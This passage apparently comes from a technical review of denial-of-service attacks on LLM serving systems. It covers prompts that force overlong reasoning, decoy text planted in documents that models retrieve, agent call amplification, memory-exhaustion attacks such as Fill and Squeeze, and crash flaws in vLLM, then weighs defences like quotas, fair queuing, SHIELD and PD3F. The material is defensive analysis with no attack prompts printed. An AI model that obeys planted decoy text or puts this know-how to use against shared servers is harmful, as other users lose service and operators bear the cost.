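| Delay of the attacker's own request | Not the main measure | Up to 191 seconds during the search | 4.7 to 105.4 seconds on the smallest model |
| Harm to other users | Tests on private servers | Simulation | Test on one GPU |

ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb also worked on models without a separate reasoning phase. Miao and colleagues say that Chatter Attack is less effective on those.

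### What the attacks did to other users

ThinkTrap is best known for cutting a server's throughput to 1% of its original level. Li and colleagues mention this figure in their abstract alongside the common limit of ten requests a minute. In their introduction, they describe a different set-up, in which a private server with 16 Huawei Ascend processors received only five attack prompts a minute. In their February 2026 conference talk, they gave a range of five to ten prompts a minute.

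One test described in detail used ten prompts a minute. It ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards (RTX 2080 Ti), using the Transformers software library instead of an engine built to serve many users. The output limit was 32,768 tokens. Each prompt added about four minutes of computation, so ten a minute created roughly forty times as much work as the server could do. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had risen from 4 to 8 gigabytes, and many requests failed or timed out. Almost any steady stream of prompts that produced very long answers would have overwhelmed this server.

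A further test is harder to dismiss because it used a proper serving engine and a model with 70 billion parameters, running on eight Ascend processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At ten attack prompts a minute, the service collapsed after dozens of prompts, even with a detector that stopped repetitive answers. The KV cache may have filled the memory. A Llama model of that size caches about 328 kB per token, and its weights take up about 140 of the 512 gigabytes. The remaining memory can hold at most about 34 answers of 32,768 tokens, if the limit was the same as in the smaller test.

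This does not show that one account could bring down a large commercial service. If the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the hardware, an attacker who needs five prompts a minute for 16 processors would need 5,000 a minute for 16,000. With a limit of ten requests a minute per account, that would take 500 accounts, far fewer than the thousands that OpenAI and Anthropic have linked to attempts to copy their models. This estimate is rough because a large provider can move traffic, add capacity and block accounts.

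Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and a first-come, first-served queue. When 10% of requests were attacks and the output limit was about 32,000 tokens, the number of ordinary requests completed fell from 8.52 to 4.28 a minute, and the attacks took 64.3% of the computing time. If a share f of requests are attacks and each takes k times as long as an ordinary request, the attacks' share of the time is

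share = f × k / (f × k + 1 − f)

The reported share corresponds to a k of about 16. With 1% attacks, Liu and colleagues report a share of 20.7%, which corresponds to a k of about 26, so the simulation doesn't give a single stable value for k. The starting figure of 8.52 requests a minute is very low for eight such GPUs, which suggests that the simulated server processed few requests at once. A server that uses continuous batching can protect ordinary users better.

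Miao and colleagues sent about 20 requests a minute, a tenth of them attacks, to vLLM running on a single Nvidia A800 GPU. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and the share of the KV cache in use rose from 0.1% to 17.3%. The average time to first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, and generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens a second. Users would not notice the extra 18 milliseconds, and 60 tokens a second is still about ten times reading speed. In this test the attack mainly used up spare capacity that a busier server would not have had, although Miao and colleagues call the effect on the service severe.

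### Documents that carry the attack

An attacker can make other people's requests use more computation by hiding text that provokes needless reasoning in a web page, a code repository or any other document that a model reads for a user. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarize a contract that contains such text. The model uses thousands of tokens on an unrelated problem, so the user waits longer and, if the service charges by the token, pays more. A popular document can affect many users this way, all with legitimate accounts.

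Kumar and colleagues developed this approach in *OverThink* (2025), planting decoy problems in material that a model retrieves. Miao and colleagues later compared four versions of it on several models and benchmarks. Output ranged from about half the normal length to seven times the normal length, so decoys are much less reliable than the headline results for other attacks suggest. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, one version used 1,355 input tokens and produced about 7,900 output tokens. These results measure output length, not harm to other users.

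Miao and colleagues list documents and untrustworthy intermediaries among the possible routes for Chatter Attack, but their experiments put the attack text directly before the question. The attack might not work from the middle of a long contract, because the model might ignore the text, or software that splits documents into passages might cut it in two or never retrieve it.

Attacks through documents also make longer prompts practical. A contract is long, so a few thousand extra tokens would attract little attention, and a low ratio of output to input doesn't hurt the attacker. Per-account limits are less useful because each victim may send only one request. If a service reads outside material, the attacker budget in its test should include the ability to place a document, even if the attacker has no accounts.

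### Agents that turn one request into many

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps. The model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and uses the result to choose the next step. One user request can therefore lead to dozens of model calls, but a per-minute limit on incoming user requests may count only the original request.

The cost usually grows faster than the number of calls, because the model receives the whole history again each time. If the first call contains c tokens and every step adds a more, then over n calls the model receives

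total input = n × c + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

If the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each later call has 1,000 more than the one before, five calls use 20,000 input tokens in total and fifty use 1,325,000, about 66 times as many. Engines that keep the cache from the previous call avoid recomputing most of this input, but the stored history still takes up memory and slows the generation of every new token.

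An attacker can make an agent issue more calls through the user's request or through what the tools return. If search results always seem incomplete, the agent may keep searching, and if a test can never pass, it may keep rewriting its code. This weakness falls under Singh and colleagues' category of excessive iteration. Extra calls also multiply the effect of over-generation. If an attack leads to ten times as many calls and each produces six times as much output, the total output is sixty times as large. When an agent can start other agents, each of them may make its own series of calls.

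Miao and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro on tasks of this kind in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which models work through a computer's command line. The average output rose from 5,980 to 15,316 tokens. That is a factor of 2.6, compared with 12 on the school mathematics problems, but the absolute increase was larger, at 9,336 tokens compared with 2,620. They didn't report the number of calls, so the attack may have lengthened each step, added steps, or both. A tester needs to log the number of calls and the length of each one separately, because a limit on the length of each answer doesn't stop an agent from making hundreds of short calls.

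## How an attacker's requests slow other users on a shared server

Over-generation attacks have had very different effects on other users. ThinkTrap brought down a server with eight processors, while Chatter Attack added 18 milliseconds to the average wait on a single GPU. The difference depends largely on whether the server had spare memory.

### Why a long answer need not delay anyone else

With continuous batching, an attacker's long answer occupies one slot in the batch for several minutes while short requests keep passing through the others.

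Wang and colleagues measured this protection by attacking Qwen3-8B, running in vLLM on one Nvidia L40S GPU with room for 16 requests in the batch. They used LoopLLM, an older over-generation attack that makes a model repeat itself. When 50 to 75% of requests were hostile, other users' time to first token (TTFT) rose by only about 3 to 5.7%. Their time per output token (TPOT) rose by about 7%, or 5 milliseconds, because the GPU must read the cache of every request in the batch at every step.

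Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the delay that one hostile request can cause:

increase in mean TTFT ≤ T / B

where T is the time the GPU needs to process the attacker's prompt and B is the number of places in the batch. If T is 100 milliseconds and B is 16, the increase is at most about 6 milliseconds. The length of the attacker's answer does not appear in the formula at all.

The formula holds only while memory is free and the server's utilisation is below 1 − 1/B, which is about 94% for 16 places. Long answers alone can push utilisation above that limit. At 50 milliseconds per token, an answer of 8,000 tokens takes 400 seconds, so 2.4 such requests a minute are enough to occupy all 16 places. Other users then have to wait for a place even if memory is free. A larger batch is harder to fill, but it also lets more requests use memory at once. With 16 places, Qwen3-8B's cache of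 about 170,000 tokens fills up only if the requests in progress average more than about 10,600 tokens each, so the small batch may have helped to keep memory free in this experiment.

### What happens when the cache fills

Suppose the cache has room for 10,000 more tokens. The next request in the queue is a 16,000-token document, followed by ten ordinary questions of 900 tokens each. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that does not fit. The ten questions wait, although all of them would fit and the GPU may have computing power to spare. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. It lasts until enough running requests finish and release their memory, which can take minutes if those requests come from an attacker and generate long answers.

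Meanwhile, the running requests keep growing. If twenty requests each gain a token every 50 milliseconds, together they fill 400 tokens of cache a second, so the remaining space for 10,000 tokens lasts 25 seconds. After that, the engine has to interrupt a request. According to vLLM's official guide, *Optimization and Tuning*, the current version of the engine discards the interrupted request's cache by default and recomputes it when there is room, which can lengthen response times.

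In the version that Wang and colleagues studied, the engine evicts the most recently admitted request. This rule protects long-running requests, which in an attack may well be the attacker's. The evicted request returns to the front of the queue. It now needs room for both its prompt and the output so far, so it can block smaller requests behind it. Its user sees the answer stop partway and resume later.

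When a server is at its memory limit, other requests growing by a few tokens can force it to evict an 8,000-token request and then process all 8,000 tokens again. Wang and colleagues say the computation this takes grows with the square of the request's length, but as with any long prompt, that is true only of attention. They call their figure an upper bound because engines can sometimes reuse part of the discarded work.

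vLLM splits long prompts into chunks by default, but this does not prevent an attacker's requests from slowing other users, because each prompt still takes up the same amount of memory.

### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues designed an attack that uses both effects. "Fill" uses up the cache, which blocks the queue, and "Squeeze" holds the server at its limit so that it keeps evicting and recomputing requests. In the main test, ordinary users sent short instructions at random intervals to a server with one L40S GPU. The table gives these users' mean TTFT in seconds, averaged over five runs.

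| Model | No attack | LoopLLM alone | ExtendAttack alone | Fill and Squeeze, plain-text prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Wang and colleagues sent ExtendAttack and the other older over-generation attack at fixed intervals. The plain-text prompts are readable requests for long answers, so a filter for gibberish would let them through.

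When LoopLLM was tested on Qwen3-8B, other users waited 1.80 seconds, twelve times as long as normal. This qualifies the result of the earlier experiment, which used the same attack, model and type of GPU. The server evicted requests 1,104 times during the later test, so it had clearly run out of memory. Wang and colleagues call the older attacks "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems, but their table supports this only for servers with spare memory.

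The advantage of Fill and Squeeze also varies by model. With plain-text prompts, it caused nine times the delay of ExtendAttack on Gemma3-12B. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone caused a delay of 13.29 seconds, two and a half times the plain-text result, and combining the two methods added only about a fifth. The gap on the DeepSeek model was wider in a further test with reasoning tasks, where ExtendAttack alone caused a delay of 10.99 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the DeepSeek model's tendency to work through unusual inputs step by step. A tester should therefore try several kinds of prompt before concluding that a server is safe from memory exhaustion.

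The claim that the attack costs 30 to 40% less should also be treated with caution. On Qwen3-8B the plain-text version cost $0.75, compared with $0.80 for LoopLLM, and on the DeepSeek model it cost more than ExtendAttack. The saving is larger compared with Engorgio, but Engorgio caused almost no delay. All the attacks on vLLM in the main test cost less than $1.20, so price would not have deterred anyone from using them against a server of this size.

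The models also differed in how waiting time was distributed across requests. On Qwen3-8B, the P99 TTFT was 400 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests contributed at least 4 seconds to the 11-second mean. On Gemma3-12B, the P99 was 168 seconds and the mean was 98, so long waits were common. With LoopLLM on the DeepSeek model, the mean was 1.07 seconds, higher than the P99 of 0.56. The slowest 1% must therefore have waited at least 50 seconds on average, a delay that the P99 alone doesn't show.

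The attack also slowed answers that users had already begun to receive. With plain-text prompts on Qwen3-8B, the mean time per output token (TPOT) rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds, so text appeared more slowly than most people read.

The number of evictions is a poor measure of delay. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM caused 3,414 evictions and a mean time to first token (TTFT) of 3.46 seconds, while Fill and Squeeze caused 1,367 evictions and a mean TTFT of 97.83 seconds. Blocking at the front of the queue probably caused most of the increase in TTFT, as Wang and colleagues argue. Testers can record vLLM's running count of evictions, but it means little without the queue length.

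Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. A version that only filled memory, without adapting to the state of the server, reached a mean time to first token (TTFT) of 3.57 seconds on Qwen3-8B, while the full attack reached 12.12 seconds in the same set of runs. A load test that sends hostile requests on a fixed schedule may therefore understate the delay a capable attacker could cause by a factor of three or more. Sending only small requests to an idle server had no effect, even with 3,462 of them.

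The type of ordinary traffic also affects which delays users see. When the other users held longer conversations, the mean TTFT on Qwen3-8B was 2.57 seconds instead of 11.05, but the TPOT was higher, at 254 milliseconds. Testers should look mainly for delays before the answer begins if the service answers short questions, and also for pauses partway through the output if it writes long documents.

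### How far the results extend

All the vLLM tests used version 0.11.2 with its default scheduling, on models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The server had no input filter and no quota on the memory one customer could hold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that strict quotas, fair queuing and hard limits on answer length would each weaken the attack, but they did not test them.

When Wang and colleagues spread the model over more GPUs and kept the attack at the same strength, four GPUs cut the delay substantially compared with two, and eight neutralised the attack. A stronger attack might still succeed against the larger server. Eight L40S GPUs can hold about twelve times as much Qwen3-8B cache as one, because the server still stores only one copy of the weights. An attacker would need at least twelve times as many tokens in progress to fill that cache, and probably more, since eight GPUs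 also finish answers sooner. If the cost of the attack rose in proportion, it would go from 75 cents to about nine dollars.

Fill and Squeeze did not slow Llama-3.1-8B, whose users waited 0.13 seconds under the attack and 0.14 without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to end its answers early. The model supports about 128,000 tokens, so the limit was probably a setting in the test. The limit can hardly be the whole explanation, and the early endings may have mattered more. Even with the limit, about two dozen full-length requests would fill the cache of a single L40S, and the server did evict requests 27 times.

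SGLang was more vulnerable than vLLM in several tests. On Gemma3-12B, the mean time to first token under LoopLLM alone was 267 seconds on SGLang, compared with 3.46 seconds on vLLM. Fill and Squeeze reached 212 seconds on SGLang, and Engorgio, which had no measurable effect on that model in vLLM, reached 201. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how SGLang admits requests. It reserves cache space for up to 4,096 tokens of future output per request, so about 41 requests can reserve a whole 170,000-token cache while most of it is still empty. In Anwar and Keshvadi's measurements, SGLang had handled heavy but ordinary traffic better than an older version of vLLM, so an operator can't infer from a normal load test which engine will hold up better under attack.

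### Whether ThinkTrap's results fit

Li and colleagues brought down a server with ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute, which seems to contradict the finding that hostile requests barely delay anyone. A rough calculation of memory demand suggests that both results can hold. Suppose attack requests with short prompts arrive at a rate of λ a second and each produces n tokens at a TPOT of τ. Once the traffic is steady,

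attack answers in progress ≈ λ × n × τ

tokens they hold in the cache ≈ λ × τ × n² / 2

In Li and colleagues' larger test, the cache could hold at most about 1.1 million tokens. If every answer ran to 32,768 tokens at 20 milliseconds per token, about 109 attack answers would be in progress at once and would need 1.8 million tokens of cache. The cache would fill after about 85 prompts, before the first answer had finished. Li and colleagues report that the service collapsed after several tens of prompts, which is in the same range. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, the same traffic would need only about 112,000 tokens, about a tenth of the cache's capacity.

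By contrast, memory was free in Wang and colleagues' first experiment, and most of the cache was free in Miao and colleagues' test of Chatter Attack. Wang and colleagues' LoopLLM test, with 1,104 evictions, further supports the distinction between free and full memory, because the same attack became harmful to other users once memory ran out.

This explanation is uncertain because the speed of 20 milliseconds per token is an assumption, and Li and colleagues plotted TTFT and throughput in this test but not cache use. The server also took requests in order of arrival, so 109 long answers may have filled all the places in the batch before they filled the memory. Either way, the attack exceeded the server's capacity. A tester can determine which limit was reached first by recording both cache use and the number of running requests.

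In Li and colleagues' smaller test, the server ran on four consumer graphics cards and had too little computing power. It slowed down markedly even when they limited answers to 256 tokens. Ten answers of that length a minute come to only 43 tokens a second, which would barely slow a modern serving engine on a single data-centre GPU.

### Heavy customers and faults in the engine

A customer with no hostile intent can cause the same kind of delay. *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two customers shared one SGLang server. One sent requests at a fixed, moderate rate, while the other sent more requests and asked for longer answers throughout. On plain SGLang, the moderate customer's time to first token (TTFT) was 66 times as long as the 3.2 seconds under FairInference, a scheduler that Bali and colleagues built to limit such delays, or about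 three and a half minutes. Under two earlier fairness schedulers, the moderate customer still waited about 30 times as long as under FairInference.

These ratios compare schedulers under the same heavy load, while Wang and colleagues' multiples compare a server under attack with one that isn't, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Bali and colleagues identify two causes of the delay. The engine takes prompts in order of arrival, which favours whoever sends the most. The heavy customer's data also pushes the other customer's cache out of memory, and the engine then has to rebuild it.

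Customers also share the software that runs the GPU, and a fault in it can delay everyone even when memory is available. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in vLLM and SGLang by fuzzing, which means automatically generating large numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. Their tool combines many individually valid requests in different ways and changes their order.

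Researchers found a combination of documented vLLM settings that let one customer's requests increase other users' time to first token (TTFT) by a factor of 1,361 and then stop their requests altogether. This happened because a single CPU process, which drives the engine for all requests, repeatedly lost its turn to run. The queue and the cache were not the cause. The server stayed up and reported no error, so monitoring that only checks whether the server is running would have missed the outage.

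The multiple of 1,361 looks so large partly because the test model was small, with half a billion parameters, and had a short normal wait. If such a model normally answers in 20 milliseconds, the delayed answer would take about 27 seconds. That would still be an outage for most purposes, but the same fault might produce a much smaller multiple in a larger model with a longer normal wait.

Zhao and colleagues report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers have confirmed. Their breakdown by type adds up to only 13: four involve performance, two involve crashes or hangs, and seven involve data leaking from one request into another. Such leaks can also affect availability, and in one case a leak sent other users' requests into longer reasoning or endless loops.

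### Crashes caused by malformed requests

An attacker who can crash the server doesn't need to request long answers or fill the cache. CVE, the public register of software flaws, lists a series of flaws that let an attacker crash vLLM. Several sites republish the advisories, including the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, and the monitoring service of Intruder, a security company. vLLM's developers have fixed all the flaws in this table.

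| Flaw | What it takes | Affected versions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server does not limit a number in the request and runs out of ordinary memory | One request, without logging in | 0.1.0 to before 0.19.0 | NixOS |
| The server mistakes text for image markers and the worker stops (models that accept images or video) | One request | 0.6.1 to before 0.20.0 | NixOS |
| The server spends unlimited time preparing a text pattern and the worker hangs | One request | Before 0.24.0 | NixOS |
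| A type of input that some models cannot handle shuts down the whole server | One request from an authorised user | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | Intruder |
| An invalid token crashes the worker that all users share | A sequence of requests | Before 0.24.0 | Intruder |
| The server accepts any number of prompts in one request and runs out of processor time, memory and places | One request from an authorised user | 0.19.0 to before 0.26.0 | NixOS |

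The first flaw affected version 0.11.2, on which Wang and colleagues tested Fill and Squeeze. Their plain-text attack used 180 requests to slow a server that an attacker could have stopped with a single request exploiting this flaw. That request does its damage before it reaches the scheduling queue, so better scheduling would not have helped. According to OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, capacity planning does not prevent the attack either, because eight GPUs behind the same faulty server process are no safer than one.

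The size of a request also doesn't show whether it is harmful. According to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026), a specially made one-pixel image could crash vLLM when it served one family of vision models.

An overload usually ends some time after the requests stop, but a crashed worker stays down until someone or something restarts it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, which covers the sequence of requests in the table, describes a loss of service for all clients until the restart. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-48944* describes an older flaw in the handling of tool descriptions that had the same effect with a single request, and lists 0.9.0 as the version that fixed it. Automatic restarts shorten the outage, but the attacker can send the request again. If a gateway resends a failed request to another worker, and each attempt crashes the worker that receives it, one request with two retries can take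 down three workers.

Severity ratings are an unreliable guide to which of these flaws to fix first. Ecosyste.ms (2026), which republishes GitHub's advisories, lists the flaw involving image markers as moderate, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) lists it as high. The flaw that lets an input shut down the whole server has a CVE score of 7.1, which counts as high, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) lists it as medium. The usual scoring system weighs confidentiality and integrity as well as availability, so a flaw that only stops the service tends to score in the middle of the scale. An operator that installs only fixes rated high or critical could leave its service open to a crash from one request.

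Such a flaw also fits "system vulnerabilities" in Article 15(5) of the AI Act far more easily than limited capacity does, so a provider would find it hard to defend running a version with a published crash bug.

Updating the software does not prevent crashes caused by combinations of valid requests that nobody has reported yet. Zhao and colleagues found one such combination in SGLang. It involved adapters, which are small add-ons that customise a shared model for different customers. When memory ran low, a mixture of requests with and without adapters led the scheduler to assemble an invalid batch, and the server process stopped. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs showed normal, successful answers until the failure. To reproduce a crash like this, a tester needs a record of every request and its arrival time, including requests that succeeded.

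## Choosing protective measures and their costs

Suppose a server can generate 5,000 tokens a second, or 300,000 a minute, which is enough for 1,200 ordinary answers of 250 tokens each. The operator limits each account to ten requests a minute. An attacker with three accounts can use all of the server's capacity without exceeding that limit, by sending ten requests a minute from each account for 10,000-token answers, or 30 requests in total.

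Operators can add many measures against an attack like this, but nearly all of them also hurt some legitimate users. The table lists the measures roughly in the order they apply to a request.

| Measure | Stops | Misses | Legitimate users it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network filtering | Packet floods, known attack machines | Costly prompts | People who share an address with an attacker |
| Identity checks | Cheap mass sign-ups | Stolen accounts, attacks hidden in documents | People without a phone number or payment card |
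| Request limit | Floods from a few accounts | Long answers, floods from many accounts | Programs that send many small requests |
| Token quota | Long answers from a few accounts | Many accounts | People with long documents |
| Memory quota | One customer filling the KV cache | Many accounts | People with long documents or conversations |
| Cap on output and reasoning | Endless answers | Agents that make many short calls | People with long tasks or hard questions |
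| Admission control (refusing requests when the server is full) | Ever-growing queues | The attacker's share of what gets in | Anyone, at random |
| Fair queuing (sharing capacity equally among customers) | One customer crowding out the rest | Many accounts, memory already in use | People with very large requests |
| Monitoring during generation | Repetitive loops | Long, fluent reasoning | People who want repetitive output, such as tables |
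| Spare capacity | Small attacks and surges | Larger attacks | Nobody directly, but it costs money |
| Fallback | Complete loss of service | Attacks that reach both systems | People whose cases need the better model |

### Network filtering and identity checks

A network filter checks addresses, connection patterns and traffic volume. It usually can't read prompts because they are still encrypted, so it would let all 30 of the attacker's requests through. Blocking one address can cut off a whole university or thousands of a mobile operator's customers. A filter may also classify customers returning after an outage as an attack, as may have happened to OpenAI's users in July 2026.

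Identity checks add a cost to each account, which hardly matters to an attacker who needs three accounts but does matter once other measures raise the number to hundreds. A stricter operator can apply one limit to all accounts that share a payment method or belong to the same company. Wang and colleagues concede that Fill and Squeeze, their attack on a server's memory, escapes per-account limits when spread over several accounts, but does not escape these shared limits. However, people at the same company then share one allowance, so a faulty script or a thief with one of the company's access keys can use it up for everyone.

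### Limits on requests, tokens and memory

A quota of 10,000 output tokens a minute would limit each attacking account to one long answer a minute. The three accounts could then use 500 tokens a second, a tenth of the server's capacity, leaving enough for 18 ordinary answers a second. A user who sends ten ordinary requests a minute needs 2,500 tokens and would not notice the quota.

Suppose a user wants a translation of a long contract, which takes 30,000 output tokens. If the server reserves the maximum length when it admits a request, it has to refuse this one, because 30,000 tokens is three times the quota. If it instead counts tokens as it generates them, it can accept the request, because at 50 milliseconds per token a single answer uses only 1,200 tokens a minute. But an attacker can then start more long answers while the count is still low, so the service must be able to pause or cut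 off answers in progress.

An hourly quota treats the translator better.

| Rule for each account | Most that three attacking accounts can take | Accounts needed to take all capacity | The 30,000-token translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests a minute | 5,000 tokens a second | 3 | Accepted |
| The same, plus 10,000 output tokens a minute | 500 tokens a second | 30 | Refused |
| The same, plus 60,000 output tokens an hour | 50 tokens a second on average | 300 | Accepted, twice an hour |

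(The last two rows assume that the server reserves the maximum length on admission.)

The hourly quota is weak because an attacker can use it all at once. Three accounts could request 180,000 tokens within a minute, which would take the server 36 seconds to produce at full output. Campaigns to copy models have also used far more than 300 accounts.

The quota should also count prompt tokens, or the attacker can switch to long prompts. But a user who wants a 500-token summary of the same 30,000-token contract then uses 30,500 tokens of quota. An operator can reduce this number by counting each prompt token as a fraction of an output token, since a server processes a prompt much faster than it generates an answer of the same length.

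Token quotas limit how much an account uses over time but not how much memory it holds at one moment. Wang and colleagues expect that a low enough quota on each customer's share of the KV cache would stop any one customer from filling it. On their server, Qwen3-8B's cache holds 170,000 tokens. A quota of one tenth of that would admit a 16,000-token document but not a request that uses the model's full context of 32,768 tokens. Ten accounts could still fill the cache together.

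### Caps on output and reasoning

A cap of 2,000 tokens per answer would cut the attacker's demand from 5,000 tokens a second to 1,000. Each attack answer's memory use over time would fall to about a twenty-fifth, because it grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. But the cap would also cut off the translator's output after the first fifteenth of the contract.

Caps work badly when they count hidden reasoning and the visible answer together. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns nothing, even though the server has done the work and the user has waited. A separate reasoning budget, after which the model must answer from the reasoning it has done so far, avoids this but somewhat lowers accuracy on hard questions. For agents, the cap has to cover the number of calls and the total tokens in a task. An operator can also keep a low default and raise the cap for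 customers who request it and have passed an identity check.

### Admission control and fair queuing

Suppose ordinary users want 10 answers a second while the three accounts attack without any quota. Total demand is 7,500 tokens a second, 50% more than the server can write. If admission control refuses a third of all requests at random, it keeps the overload from getting worse: the queue stays short and accepted requests get quick answers. But because it doesn't distinguish the attacker from ordinary users, a third of ordinary requests get an error, and the attacker still takes 3,333 tokens a second, two thirds of the capacity.

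Fair queuing does take account of who sends the requests. If 97 ordinary users and the three attackers are active, each is entitled to 50 tokens a second. The ordinary users need only about 26 each, so they get all they need and the attackers share the rest. When the server is quiet, the translator can use all the free capacity, which a fixed quota would not allow. The weakness is again that an attacker can use many accounts. With 900 attacking accounts and 100 ordinary ones, the ordinary users together would be entitled to a tenth of the capacity, or two answers a second.

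Wang and colleagues expect that either fair queuing or skip-ahead admission would remove most of the blocking that Fill and Squeeze causes at the front of the queue. Skip-ahead admission lets small requests pass a large one that does not fit in memory. But running requests would still hold their memory, so other users' answers would still arrive slowly. Wang and colleagues also warn that aggressive fairness can starve users with long contexts. If small requests keep taking memory as it becomes free, a large request may never get enough.

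The attack also depends on timing, because the attacker judges how full the server is by how fast tokens arrive. A provider can hide the timing by buffering the output and sending it in larger pieces. This makes the attack less efficient, but every user sees text appear in bursts.

### Screening prompts before they run

The way to screen prompts that takes the least computation is to measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *PD3F* that ordinary prompts had a perplexity of 14.6 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gibberish prompts of an attack called GCG-DoS scored about 5,100, while those of AutoDoS, an attack that uses fluent English, scored 3.4. A filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity therefore stops GCG-DoS but not AutoDoS.

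*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) screens prompts in three stages. The first compares a prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks. The second looks for known attack fragments inside longer text. The third uses a separate language model to judge whether the prompt is likely to cause an excessively long answer. If an attack passes all three stages and the answer is excessively long, another component tests parts of the prompt on a copy of the model until it finds the part responsible, then adds that part to the database. For a new type of attack, SHIELD also rewrites the judge's instructions.

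The table gives F1 scores for attacks on Llama 2. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Older language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

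SHIELD has a clear lead only on AutoDoS. The perplexity filter scores slightly higher on EOGen and is close behind on two other attacks, although Sivaroopan and colleagues write that SHIELD consistently has the highest score. The database started with 15 prompts from each type of attack, so the scores measure how well SHIELD recognises types already in the database.

SHIELD doesn't report an overall false-alarm rate. The ordinary prompts in its tests were mostly school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, few of which call for a long answer. One of its rules for AutoDoS flags requests for about seven or more detailed items, so a teacher who asks for ten exercises with worked solutions would probably trigger it.

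The checks also take time: 97 milliseconds for the first stage, 63 for the second and 1,600 for the third. An attack caught early skips the third stage, but a legitimate prompt has to pass all three, so every ordinary user waits about 1.8 seconds longer for the first token. At 20 requests a second, about 32 third-stage checks would be running at any moment, and they need hardware too.

Sivaroopan and colleagues leave open how to defend against attackers who adapt to SHIELD. By design, SHIELD learns a new attack only after an example has got through. Each such example also sets off test runs on the copy of the model, so an attacker who keeps inventing variants could make the defence itself use a lot of computing power. Attackers can also target the judge with prompts that make it write endlessly. Sivaroopan and colleagues propose limiting its output and treating any prompt that reaches the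 limit as suspicious, which could add false alarms.

### Monitoring answers and slowing suspicious customers

Monitoring during generation checks what the model is writing, so it doesn't need to guess about the prompt. However, an answer that the monitor stops after 2,000 tokens has already used as much output as eight ordinary answers. The ThinkTrap tests also showed that detecting repetition is not enough.

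PD3F combines monitoring with a form of fair queuing. It records five values for each request: running time, peak GPU memory, peak GPU use, prompt length and answer length. From three of these it calculates

consumption index = ‖(running time, GPU use, answer length)‖ / ‖the same values for an average ordinary request‖

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of squares. The formula adds seconds, GPU use and tokens without rescaling them, so the number of tokens dominates. A 4,096-token answer on a service whose average is 250 would score about 15 or 16, close to the ratio of the lengths. A second index measures how closely the pattern of time, memory, prompt length and answer length resembles past ordinary requests. PD3F derives the normal range of each index from the quartiles of those requests.

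Each user has a separate queue and a reputation score. Ordinary requests keep the score up, and a request that exceeds the thresholds on both indices lowers it sharply. PD3F serves the users with the highest scores first and also sets a limit on answer length from the score:

limit = minimum + (score / initial score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum limit is twice the length of the average answer. With a maximum of 4,096 tokens and an average of 250, a user whose score has fallen by half would have a limit of about 2,300. Beyond the limit, PD3F makes the end marker increasingly likely instead of cutting the answer off. In one demonstration with a limit of 1,000 tokens, AutoDoS answers ended around that length.

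Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models, with ten ordinary users who sent five requests each. The reported totals correspond to 60 requests, which suggests two attackers. Under the AutoDoS attack, PD3F completed up to about five times as many ordinary requests as first-come, first-served scheduling. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing PD3F's scheduler with a simple rotation among users cut the number of ordinary requests completed per minute from 1.71 to 0.82. Removing the control on answer length more than doubled the total running time.

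PD3F's fivefold gain was measured on a server that handled only one request at a time, a setting chosen to maximise the effect of the defence. It is therefore a poor guide to what PD3F would add to an engine with continuous batching, where one long answer need not block other requests.

PD3F can also slow a service that is not under attack. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut throughput by 40%, from 0.63 to 0.38 requests a minute. On the other five models, the change ranged from a 5% loss to a 24% gain. Zhang and colleagues describe PD3F as preserving normal performance.

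PD3F reports its false positive rate as the share of alarms that were wrong, but the term normally means the share of ordinary requests that raise an alarm. The reported rate averaged about 1% but reached 6.6% on the Mistral model. If the test contained equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests, PD3F flagged about 7% of the ordinary ones with Mistral. At that rate, if 1% of real traffic were attacks, nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. The ordinary prompts in this test, like those in SHIELD's, mostly need short answers.

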